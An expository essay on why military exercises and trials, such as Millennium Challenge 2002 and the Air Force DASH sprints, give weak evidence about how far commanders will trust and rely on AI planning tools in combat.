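# Military exercises as evidence of how commanders will trust AI in combat

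## Trust, reliance and the kinds of military trial

Armed forces test artificial intelligence (AI) with their officers before relying on it in war. Many of the tools are decision-support systems, which give commanders information or recommendations but leave the decision to them. For example, a staff preparing to cross a river might have such a system propose and compare several courses of action (plans for carrying out the task) before the commander picks one. Officers encounter these tools in exercises, demonstrations, simulators and surveys, and the organisers often draw conclusions about how commanders will treat their advice in combat.

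Officers may say they trust an AI tool after it performs well in an exercise, but this is not enough to show that commanders will use it properly in war. That conclusion requires three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: from what officers say to what they do, from what they do when the tool performs well to what they do when it fails, and from an exercise to a war.

### Trust and reliance

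Trust is a person's attitude towards an adviser, meaning how far they expect it to be right. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether they act on it, check it or override it. People have calibrated trust when their trust matches how often the adviser is right in the situation at hand. Suppose a route-planning tool is right 19 times in 20 while its maps are up to date, but 12 times in 20 once the enemy has started blowing up bridges. An officer who expects 19 good routes in 20 throughout has calibrated trust at first, but far too much trust once the bridges start to go. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists calibrated trust among the areas where early testing avoids costly rework.

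A trust rating is not enough to predict how much a commander will rely on an AI tool. In an invented example, Major Reed and Major Shaw both use a tool to route supply convoys. On the questionnaire after the exercise, Reed rates their trust in it 6 out of 7 and Shaw rates theirs 2. But Reed habitually compares every route with the latest engineer reports before signing, while Shaw, who has eleven convoys to send before dawn and no help, signs each route unread. When the tool sends a convoy towards a bridge that fell an hour ago, Reed stops the convoy and Shaw lets it go, the opposite of what a researcher would expect from the questionnaires alone. Time, workload, orders and the means of checking all affect reliance, and a trust rating does not measure them.

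Military analysts met a version of this problem long before AI. In *The Practice of Military Experimentation* (2003), Brian McCue, who spent four years as an analyst with the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, lists reliance on participants' opinions among the obstacles to good work. In one trial, Marines said they liked an experimental gun sight but scored lower with it than with the ordinary one. American submarine captains in the Pacific during the Second World War disliked their new air-search radar because they feared that Japanese aircraft were homing in on its signal. They did see more aircraft with the radar on, but analysis showed that the number of aircraft near the submarines had not risen. The radar was picking up planes that lookouts would have missed. McCue still sees some value in opinions, and recalls young Marines telling a general that a piece of equipment would not work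 for them. Ratings are decent evidence of what officers think, but the gun sight trial shows that people can perform worse with equipment they like.

### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and an officer can follow it or reject it.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Warranted reliance | Algorithm aversion: the officer loses the benefit of good advice |
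| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error: the officer acts on a mistake | Warranted rejection |

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. It causes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and these belong in the bottom left cell. It also causes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. These fall outside the table because there was no advice to follow or reject. Algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, belongs in the top right. A single entry in either cell proves little about the officer. Someone who follows an adviser that is nearly always right will sometimes, through bad luck, follow it into a mistake that nobody could have spotted. An error is much stronger evidence of automation bias when the officer had contrary evidence available.

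Whether commission or aversion errors matter more depends on how much harm each does. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, an officer who accepts all of them makes 10 commission errors. A sceptical officer who catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects 20 good recommendations makes 22 errors, 2 of commission and 20 of aversion. The sceptic does better only if a commission error does more than two and a half times as much harm as an aversion error. That is easy to believe when the advice is about where to drop a bomb, but harder when it is about the order of vehicles in a column. There is therefore no single rate of agreement that a trial could treat as "proper use" in war.

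### Exercises, demonstrations, experiments and tests

The events that produce this evidence have different purposes, and the people who pay for them want different things, though the events look much alike, with officers at screens and a simulated enemy on the map.

The National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) defines a training exercise as a manoeuvre or simulated wartime operation for training and evaluation. The commander wants a unit that can fight at short notice, and does not want to be seen to fail. *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* (Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman, 2021), which draws lessons from a 2019 event that joined a US-Japanese exercise to an Army cyber experiment, describes exercises as "must not fail" and experiments as "safe to fail". If a unit in an exercise does something unexpected, the controllers add later events to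 steer it back to its training objectives rather than stopping and rerunning the episode. Most exercises end in victory for the friendly side, and the record consists mainly of what experienced observers noticed. An AI tool included in an exercise is used in a single run, which is not repeated without the tool.

A demonstration is meant to show that something works. Developers and programme managers want demonstrations because they need support from users and budget holders. According to CCRP's *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), the handbook of a Pentagon research programme on command and control, demonstrations display existing knowledge to people unfamiliar with it, using mature technology in a setting the organisers arrange for the purpose. The handbook warns that the Department of Defense more than once moved equipment from a demonstration into a very different setting, where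 it failed because nobody had adapted it. Park (2021), in *Deconflicting Exercises and Experimentation Under Global Integration*, describes demonstrations as scripted events that keep the chance of failure low, and classes Millennium Challenge 2002 as one, although its organisers called it an experiment.

McCue uses a story to explain what is wrong with generalising from such an event. A town needs a doctor, and when a stranger claims to be one, the townspeople have him prove it by taking out a dog's appendix. He does it well and they keep him. Years later another stranger arrives and offers, unasked, to take out a dog's appendix, and they throw him out. The operation is the same, but the townspeople chose the first man's test and the second man chose his own, so only the first test could serve as a sample of what the man could do. A developer who picks the scenario in which an AI planner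 performs is like the second stranger.

A warfighting experiment varies a capability or a condition to see the effect. It serves researchers and the people who write new concepts of war, who can learn as much from a failure as from a success. According to McCue, an experiment needs an event with more than one possible outcome, a question with more than one possible answer, and a matching of outcomes to answers, normally fixed in advance. A chemist, for example, knows before dipping litmus paper that red means acid and blue means base. An event with only one possible outcome is a demonstration, even if it is called an experiment. Some experiments are loose and exploratory. The CCRP handbook reports that the Marine Corps once gave a battalion GPS when it was new, allowed it a few days to work out how to use the system, and then put it through a standard desert exercise that many other battalions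 had done, which gave a rough comparison. The handbook calls such trials discovery experiments and says that they typically lack the control needed to establish cause and effect.

In an operational test, ordinary military users try out near-final equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat, so that officials can decide whether to buy or field it. Michael DiGennaro, a technologist at the US Army's Operational Test Command, says the question about effectiveness is whether the new system helps soldiers do their job better than what they use now. Tests are stricter than experiments. McCue describes a trial in which it was clear after a few attempts that a targeting device was not working. In a true test, the team would have carried on and reported that it did not work. Because this was an experiment, they handed it to the manufacturer's representative, who had it running in minutes, and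 went on to measure its accuracy.

The operational test is the closest of the four to an official check on reliance. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers of AI-enabled systems are to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it in time. But the version issued in December 2024 did not apply to generative AI, which can draft a plan in prose.

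These labels overlap in practice. The CCRP handbook counts demonstrations as a type of experiment, and the National Research Council's definition of a military experiment includes demonstrating things. An event's label is therefore a poor guide to the evidence it provides. McCue's question of whether the event could have turned out differently is more useful. If nothing the officers were likely to do would have led the organisers to report that the officers distrusted the tool or trusted it too much, the event did not test their trust.

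### Four requirements for a valid experiment

Richard Kass, a psychologist who worked for many years on US Army field tests and joint experiments, sets four requirements for an experiment in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) and explains them with one example. A force suspects that it needs new sensors to find targets that appear only briefly. It holds a two-day exercise, uses its present sensors on the first day and the new ones on the second, and compares the percentage of targets that the operators detect each day.

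**The unit must be able to use the new capability.** If the sensors break down, or the operators have had too little training, the second day yields no useful measurement. Kass considers it almost a truism that the main lesson from most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. Likewise, officers who ignore an AI adviser may distrust it, or they may not know how to use it.

**The experimenters must be able to detect a change.** Detections vary with the weather, the time of day, the operators and the kind of target, and a two-day trial may include too few targets to tell an improvement from chance. More observations and steadier conditions help.

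**They must be able to isolate the cause.** If detections rise on the second day, the new sensors may be the reason, but the operators have also had a day's practice at finding these targets and might have improved with the old equipment. Kass (2009) gives a numerical example in *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, a set of slides for Pentagon testers. In the example, the old and new equipment are equally good, and practice alone raises the score from 1 on Monday to 2, 3 and 4 on the following days. The total for each set of equipment then depends only on the order in which the two are used.

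| Order, Monday to Thursday | Total with old equipment | Total with new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Old, old, new, new | 3 | 7 |
| Old, new, old, new | 4 | 6 |
| Old, new, new, old | 5 | 5 |

Only the last order gives the true answer, and it does so because the practice effect grows evenly. If the operators learned everything on Monday and scored 1, 4, 4 and 4, the same order would give the old equipment 5 and the new equipment 8. Trials can also give the old and new equipment to separate groups, but the groups may differ in skill. Trials of AI planners have the same problem when a staff plans by hand first and with the machine afterwards, because the staff already knows the ground and the enemy the second time.

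The result must relate to actual operations, which requires real units, a realistic scenario and an enemy who reacts. The slides warn against the "golden crew", a team trained so much more than an ordinary unit that its results do not carry over.

### Control against realism

Kass argues that no single experiment can fully meet all four requirements, because improving one tends to weaken another. To detect a change and identify its cause, experimenters repeat the same situation under the same conditions. But repetition gives the players a familiarity with the scenario that commanders in war would not have. To make the results relevant to war, experimenters allow free play, in which the opposing force chooses its own actions and may win. But then no two runs are alike, and a difference between them could have many causes.

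Kass compares four methods on this basis. Computer simulations that run without people are the best of them for finding causes, because the analyst can replay one battle hundreds of times while changing a single factor. Critics doubt how well their assumptions match real operations, and a worse defect for the study of trust is that they include no commander. In a war game, two sides of real officers play out a campaign, but two plays of the same campaign differ in so many ways that the cause of any change is unclear. Experiments that put a real staff in front of a simulated battle fall in between. They capture human decisions, though people often play differently against a computer than against a human enemy. Field experiments come closest to operations but seldom include more than one or two runs. Kass recommends a campaign of several experiments that make up for each other's weaknesses.

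How much a trial should favour control over realism depends on the decision it has to inform. Kass advises control where the expected effect is small and its exact size matters, and realism where the effect is expected to be large and the question is whether it still appears with typical units. Automation bias fits neither case well, because its effect cannot be assumed to be large and may also depend on the fatigue, danger and haste that a controlled session leaves out.

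### Why the adviser has to be wrong

Because large exercises are expensive and offer few runs, Kass advises organisers to choose the scenario that gives the new capability its best chance. If it fails there, it will most likely fail elsewhere, though a success leaves harder conditions untested. This advice makes sense for equipment, but the most favourable scenario for an AI adviser is the one in which it makes the fewest mistakes. That scenario reveals the least about deference, which means accepting advice without checking it or despite one's own contrary evidence.

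Suppose a share *p* of the adviser's recommendations are right, and an officer follows a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The officer then follows the advice in a proportion *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* of cases. A deferential officer has a high *b* and a discerning officer has a low *b*, but both may have an *a* close to 1. If the adviser never errs, *p* equals 1 and the second term disappears, so the trial can be used to estimate *a* but not *b*. Reed and Shaw would have identical records in such a trial, because each would sign all twenty good routes.

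Organisers cannot count on an adviser making mistakes by chance during an exercise. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time and gives a staff 20 independent recommendations over two days, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Otherwise, the most likely outcome is a single mistake, which is not enough to estimate a rate. Even that mistake is useful only if someone recognises it, and in a free-running exercise the officers who accepted a bad plan may never learn that it was bad. To measure deference, a trial therefore needs enough wrong advice to estimate how often officers accept it, and a control staff (the neutral team that runs the event and rules on outcomes) that knows which advice is wrong.

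## Scripted exercises and demonstrations

Organisers of large military events rarely give officers wrong advice on purpose. Many such events are success-oriented exercises, meaning that the planners expect the friendly side, or the equipment on show, to succeed. Planners can make success certain without cheating, through many ordinary decisions as they book aircraft, look after the troops, write objectives that will satisfy the people paying, and invite guests. The best documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American experiment whose enemy commander, Paul Van Riper, wrote a memorandum listing the restrictions he had met. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024).

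### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command, which then ran the Pentagon's joint experiments, held Millennium Challenge 2002 from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls it the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history up to then. In a scenario set in 2007, a "Blue" American task force of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced a "Red" opposing force of 90. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, playing a rogue commander in a Gulf state.

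The command wrote in the opening summary of its final report, published by the Hoover Institution, that it wanted to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade, given a set of supporting concepts. One of these, operational net assessment, was the event's nearest equivalent to an AI adviser. Analysts combined information from separate intelligence systems and laid it out as causes and effects, so that a staff could see what would probably happen if Blue struck a particular target.

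People did this work largely by hand, but Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's concept development, had once hoped for a "smart box" that would take a commander's problem and return courses of action. He recalled imagining it two years earlier at a press briefing that September, published by the Department of Defense as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He also regretted that the command had promoted the assessment as a tool that would see and know everything. Bell's staff had orders to use the assessment, so their experience with it bears on how staffs treat machine advice.

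Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. His forces avoided using the radio where they could, sending sensitive orders by courier and signalling to aircraft with lights from the airfield towers. They then fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. By Zenko's account, Red sank 19 ships in five or ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had the virtual ships refloated, and within days the organisers had taken over many of Red's decisions.

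### How success gets built in

The process starts with the wording of the objectives. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, quotes an exercise directive that gave the purpose as to "demonstrate and assess" the concept, and experimental objectives that used verbs such as develop, demonstrate, provide and support. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it. According to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, Kernan told an official news service before the exercise that he expected some of the things being tested to fail and most to work.

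This wording did not guarantee a favourable verdict. Kernan afterwards put forward only two of the four main concepts, and held back operational net assessment because the tools to support it did not exist yet. But objectives also affect what observers write down. If their form asks how the tool supported each decision, they may have nowhere to record a decision that the tool made worse, or one where the commander ignored it and did well. A count of how often officers used the tool can then be mistaken for a measure of how much they trusted it.

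Live events fix an exercise's timetable. The transport aircraft for the landing were available for only 36 hours, and the whole exercise had to fit into about 17 days. On 29 July the exercise director judged that Blue had not done enough to make a landing possible. From then on, the director bypassed Van Riper and sent guidance to the officer acting as Red's chief of staff, so that Red's simulated forces would match the live drop.

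In war, a commander who doubts the reports about enemy air defences can wait for another reconnaissance flight. Kernan said that a real force would have waited if Red had contaminated the landing area with persistent chemicals. Bell could not wait, so the landing is no evidence that Bell believed what the staff's systems reported. Van Riper thought those reports were wrong in at least one respect, because Blue's damage assessment had apparently missed that earlier strikes had destroyed all of Red's SA-20 air-defence missiles.

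The control staff also tell the opposing force what it may not do. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there were too few people to run the simulation round the clock. It could not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf, because the game skipped the 17 days in which they arrived. The organisers turned down a request to have terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's troops, because the deployment program was running on a computer with little spare memory and they could not interrupt it. They twice refused Red chemical weapons, saying first that using them did not fit the character written for the enemy commander, and later that Blue's response would need a higher security classification than the exercise had. Zenko adds that Red had to put its air defences in the open and hold its fire against Blue's transport aircraft.

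These reasons are understandable, but the restrictions removed many of the enemy actions that a staff's information system would be least likely to predict. Officers who have used the system only under such rules may trust it too much in war.

Blue also had equipment that did not exist yet. It fired 117 of one type of interceptor missile during the event, but the Navy did not expect the first 50 until 2008, a year after the scenario's date. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's apparent success against ballistic missiles.

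When the friendly side loses units anyway, the control staff can give them back. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare used the simulation results to assess the damage from Red's first strike, but the control staff ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the staff worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". The staff later made similar adjustments to air and land forces.

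Restoring destroyed units hides the consequences of misplaced reliance. Everyone at Millennium Challenge knew the fleet had been lost, and Bell's team fended off Red's later attacks, so they learned from that loss. Less visible rulings may have taught the wrong lesson. On 5 August Bell decided to bomb the last of Red's chemical weapons sites, and the control staff ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and that nobody had been hurt. At the Department of Defense briefing, Kernan and Cash both described a strike on such weapons that would in reality have spread the agent, with what Kernan called horrific effects on civilians. If this was the same strike, the official result of the game counted a failed plan as a complete success.

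Rulings can also make it impossible to say why a plan failed. Blue could not gather enough force to retake four disputed islands, so the control staff had Red surrender two of them. Van Riper lists three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty. The designers may have made Red too strong, the assessment tool may have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation may have left Red with units it should have lost. Only the second would be a reason to distrust the tool, and after the surrender no one could find out which was right.

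Scripting is the most serious problem for studying reliance when it supplies the information that the system is supposed to find. Blue's sensors could not locate the enemy commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the control staff scripted his location daily until he was killed, as planned, in a raid on 9 August. Red's air-defence units received orders on 29 July to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes to set conditions". Any that survived were to be switched off the next morning. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Hobbins may have had other strikes in mind, and the aircraft might have succeeded without help, but strikes on radars that were switched on by order don't test whether a staff can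 find radars that the enemy is hiding.

Something similar happened with a commander's judgement of the assessment tool. At the review on 1 August, Bell spoke at length about a planned special-operations raid on a terrorist group, and the participants took his remarks as a sign that the tool could help plan a decisive blow without large forces. According to Van Riper, the information had come directly from the control staff's special-operations cell to Blue's staff, and the organisers later "reversed-engineered" the operation to link it to the tool's database.

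Cash told reporters what sounds like the same story. Bell had struggled to choose between a large conventional attack and a small operation against a few individuals, until the operations officer used the assessment to produce a matrix that persuaded him to choose the small operation. If Van Riper is right about the raid, and Cash was describing the same one, Bell's confidence rested on information that the tool had not found. The story would then be weaker evidence than it appears that a commander will set aside a career's habits because of a tool's analysis.

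Rehearsal also teaches operators which questions a system handles well, and they stop asking the others. An observer at the final event then sees smooth cooperation and learns little about how a new user would cope. In the two years before Millennium Challenge, the command ran 39 smaller experiments and other events, which Kernan said had given it a high degree of confidence in the concepts. The main headquarters at Millennium Challenge was not a rehearsed team, because the Army had sent the original one to Afghanistan in June and its replacement, III Corps, joined with less than two weeks' notice. But the 55 specialists whom the command lent to III Corps knew the tools well, and the command had issued everyone identical hardware and software, so nobody had to make different services' systems work together.

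Finally, important guests make it harder for the organisers to let anything go wrong in front of them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld came to endorse the event, and NATO's secretary general came for a preview with the alliance's ambassadors. Cash remembered several senior commanders who saw new tools working in the command's laboratories and said, "I want one of those now." The tools existed nowhere else, and Cash said they would have melted if someone had taken the roof off and let the sun in. The commanders wanted the tools after watching someone else use them in the only place where they worked, without having to base any decision on them.

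### The staff that missed the attack

The most useful evidence about reliance comes from the first days, before the organisers took over Red's decisions. Cash, who could see both sides, knew that Red was preparing to strike and wondered why Blue's staff did not. The assessment tool was supposed to show them, but it gave no warning. Bell did sense that the strike was coming. He and the other commanders talked over a shared network for much of the day, and the staff's recommendations did not match their instinct.

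This is weak evidence of automation bias, although it looks like an omission error. Cash said the organisers had tightly constrained the staff, telling them to use these tools without changing their ordinary planning procedure. The staff may therefore have used the tool more out of obedience than trust. No second staff faced the same attack without the tool for comparison. Bell's instinct did not save the ships, and Cash asked why nobody had acted to prevent the attack.

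Van Riper gives reasons to doubt that missing information was the whole problem. He quotes an assessment dated 15 July, before the event began, in which analysts noted that Red's training was consistent with an attempt to hit a major American ship with surface and air weapons at almost the same time. The tool's database also described how Red avoided radio and phones, but Blue seemed to keep relying on its usual technical methods. The control staff's intelligence cell assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main communications, and dropped the idea only after detailed briefings.

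If the warning signs were in the data, there are at least two explanations. The staff may never have found them, which would point to poor software or too little training. Or they may have read and dismissed them, which would be closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. Observers would have needed a log of what the staff opened, when they opened it and what they made of it to tell which explanation was right. The observers had plenty of data. The command put about 200 people on the analysis, and Kernan said a month later that they were overwhelmed.

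### The command's defence

Kernan denied having arranged the result. He argued that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, when it was an experiment whose organisers had to create the conditions they wanted to study. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same distinction, saying that organisers can tinker with an experiment, while an exercise is closer to free play (Nextgov, 2002). Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman make nearly the opposite distinction, in which the exercise is the event that must not fail. But before the event, Kernan himself had called it free play in which Red could win. He later said he wished he had not used the phrase "free play".

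The practical defence is stronger. Thousands of troops were waiting at live sites, and halting the game after the fleet sank would have wasted their training. One unnamed officer, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said that both sides had worked under constraints and added, "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever."

Kernan also disputed that the sinking proved much. The live ships had to stay in prescribed training lanes, and the simulation placed their virtual counterparts in the same positions, close to shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems, which had been firing at commercial traffic. Because the linked simulations had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, the naval officer who assessed the damage removed every hit by air-launched missiles, which spared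 one cruiser. This adjustment did not account for the ships' unrealistic positions, so the size of Red's victory remains uncertain.

Whether the restrictions mattered depends on what the organisers wanted to learn. Kernan said one raid was meant mainly to test whether the commander could gather intelligence, reach a decision and get orders down the chain in very little time, rather than whether he could win. A scripted enemy is good enough for that test, but it can't show whether the staff should have believed their picture of the enemy, because the script supplied part of that picture.

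The command came close to conceding this in its 752-page final report, which did not reach the public for years. Zenko quotes its admission that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". The command acknowledged that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory, and that changes to the rules of engagement had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage.

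Van Riper was not a neutral witness. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the Pentagon's high-technology ideas who doubted from the start that the organisers would play fair. In his memorandum, Van Riper rates most of the restrictions and artificialities as having a moderate or significant effect on the assessment. He rates a few as minor, such as the one-sided news coverage, and allows that the event may have helped develop procedures. He concludes that the organisers could present it only as a training exercise.

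An outside review came to a similar view of the assessment tool. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) praised several results, especially the finding that a small team of specialists could quickly turn an ordinary headquarters into an effective joint one. The board was less persuaded by operational net assessment and had trouble understanding what it was. It also complained that the command had confused what happened in the experiment with interpretations and opinions about it, and had given too much weight to ideas that only looked promising. The board saw only short presentations of the results and did not examine the experiment's design.

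### Showcase experimentation

Critics disagree about how unusual Millennium Challenge was. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), one of whom had served on the Red team, say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers of wargaming use it as a "poster child" for how not to run a game. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had set up the joint experimentation directorate and was the last head of the command that became Joint Forces Command, saw a general problem. In his half of Gehman and Dubik (2004), *Military Transformation and Joint Experimentation*, he blames how the Pentagon pays for things. Budget officials want to know what they will get for their money, and they dislike requests for millions of dollars to discover something unknown. So the programme comes under pressure to deliver results on schedule, and a team that can promise its results in advance is only demonstrating what it already believes.

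Gehman writes that experimentation programmes often make the mistake of staging demonstrations to prove the worth of a "pet innovation". He recommends breaking a battle into parts, holding as many conditions constant as possible, and repeating the trial many times. Because nobody can afford to do this on a large scale, he suggests simulations with human players and seminar war games, and warns against measuring progress by the number of troops or aircraft involved. The Defense Science Board also recommended smaller and more frequent experiments, in which competent opposing teams challenge the concepts at every step.

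People in the organisations that run these events also have personal reasons to avoid bad news. McCue's 2003 paper for CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, lists fear of failure, an emphasis on winning and pandering to the participating unit among the obstacles to good experiments. Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army lieutenant general, drew on both Gehman and the CNA work in *Project Convergence*, a late 2020 opinion article in Breaking Defense. He argued that the more time, money, participants and attention an experiment receives, the greater the temptation to turn it into a show. In the extreme case, organisers fix the results in advance to avoid embarrassment and use the event to win support for their budget.

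Spoehr wrote about the Army's new experiment in linking sensors to weapons, which ran for about a month at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in the summer of 2020. Drones, aircraft and satellites passed target coordinates to weapons through AI-enabled software. A system called FIRESTORM, which had practised on many repetitions, recommended the best weapon for each target. Spoehr thought the event a success, but worried about the plans to add other services, allies and a link to the Air Force's command network within a year or two. FIRESTORM made its recommendations without live enemy troops or jamming, which the Army had promised to add the following year.

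The Army's openness about failures is the best reply to this criticism. In 2020 one Gray Eagle drone found a target and tried to send an attack order to another, but the network connection dropped. The Army publicly acknowledged the failure. General John Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said the project "isn't about always getting it right" and that the point was to find weaknesses before soldiers used the equipment in combat.

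The 2021 event was larger, with 110 technologies, and the number of links between sensors and weapons rose from six to 27. Ordinary soldiers did much of the work that scientists had done the year before, and the Army dropped the live demonstrations from the media day. According to Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army 'struggling' to see joint battlefield*, the staff had expected a shared picture of the battlefield to be the easiest goal and found it the hardest. A commander who wanted to see what every service saw would have needed four screens. Murray blamed procedures more than technology, and the Joint Staff sent a team to Yuma to look at the incompatible message formats. Colonel André Abadie, who helped lead the planning, said that teams were allowed to fail as long as they could show what they had learned.

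These reports are evidence against the claim that large events always become shows. But the Army described failures of equipment and procedure, such as a dropped connection or a fourth screen, which are obvious to everyone present. If FIRESTORM recommends the wrong weapon and an officer approves it, the mistake may go unnoticed. The figures the Army published for 2021, such as 15 types of sensor and 19 types of weapon, count connections, not how often officers approved wrong recommendations.

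Scripts are also useful, most obviously in training. Cash had commanded the National Training Center, where Army units fight a resident opposing force. He explained that the enemy's soldiers there may act freely but their commander may not, because the enemy's job is to create the conditions that the visiting unit needs to practise against. Scripts also help keep exercises safe, since live aircraft and ships share space with civilian traffic. Even pure research needs some control. Bradford and Gellert, two retired colonels at the Army War College, call for a skilled, unscripted opposing force, but in the same article they ask organisers to control what they can to isolate the effect they are studying. They cite Millennium Challenge as a good example of an enemy in free play, although the enemy played freely for only a few days.

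A control staff could use a script to test reliance instead of hiding it. It could plan for a false report to enter the assessment database on the third day and have observers record who notices. The script for Millennium Challenge was flawed because it steered events towards a Blue victory, but a script that includes errors would give every staff the same problem at the same moment, which free play cannot do. Unplanned departures from a script can also be informative, as they were in some tests of the Patriot air-defence missile.

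Lenient tests can also be reasonable for new ideas. If a trial passes a bad idea, the only consequence may be another trial, whereas a harsh first test can end a good idea permanently. Kass advises starting with the most favourable scenario for similar reasons, and this advice suits early efforts such as the Air Force's DASH trials of AI planning tools.

The history of Millennium Challenge gives this argument some support. In Unified Vision 2001, an earlier experiment, the control staff announced that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the experiment had corroborated its ideas about effects-based operations, a way of planning strikes around their wider consequences. A year later, after the larger Millennium Challenge, Kernan judged that those ideas were not ready. Millennium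 Challenge had exposed a mistake that went uncorrected in Unified Vision, though Kernan still expected the ideas to become American doctrine.

Leniency is riskier when an exercise tests people's trust than when it tests a concept. An organisation can send a weak concept back for more work, but the officers who took part go on to their next posts with the confidence they gained. Cash reported that the commander of III Corps had praised the event by saying he would never fight the same way again.

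## US service trials of AI planning tools

The US Air Force tests AI planning tools on a much smaller scale than Millennium Challenge. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets. The battle managers work through simulated problems by hand and then with the tools. Officials have published how fast the tools are, how many plans they produce and what share of the plans would work, but not how often battle managers accepted a plan that would not work, which would show how much they defer to the tools.

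The organisers base the trials on an Air Force scheme that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each trial in 2025 covered one of the 13. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the scheme, as saying "We're not professional scientists" and adding that the team was trying to use the scientific method.

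### The three trials of 2025

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested tools for deciding what to do about an object on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a team of military coders built the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), was written for the public affairs office of the wing that oversees the host unit. It reports that with the tools, the teams' average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as people's.

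The battle managers always worked by hand first. Breaking Defense also reported, in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, that their second scenario was similar to the first but not identical. Kass warns about this order, because practice could explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, though hardly all of it.

For DASH 2, in July, six companies and a military team built software to pick the best available weapon for a given target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with comparable accuracy. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A single change to one tool's algorithm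 would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said recommendations arrived 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two officers may have been timing different stages of the task. Neither explained whether the time included a battle manager checking the answer, which would take up much of the time saved if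 done properly.

Claude also said that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. The mistakes were subtle. In an example reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon. A battle manager can't spot this mistake from the recommendation alone. They have to know how the weapon finds its target and check the weather.

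DASH 3, held in September, was the most ambitious of the three. Six companies and a military team built tools to produce whole courses of action, including the refuelling aircraft, jammers and other support that a strike needs. The operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators considered 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

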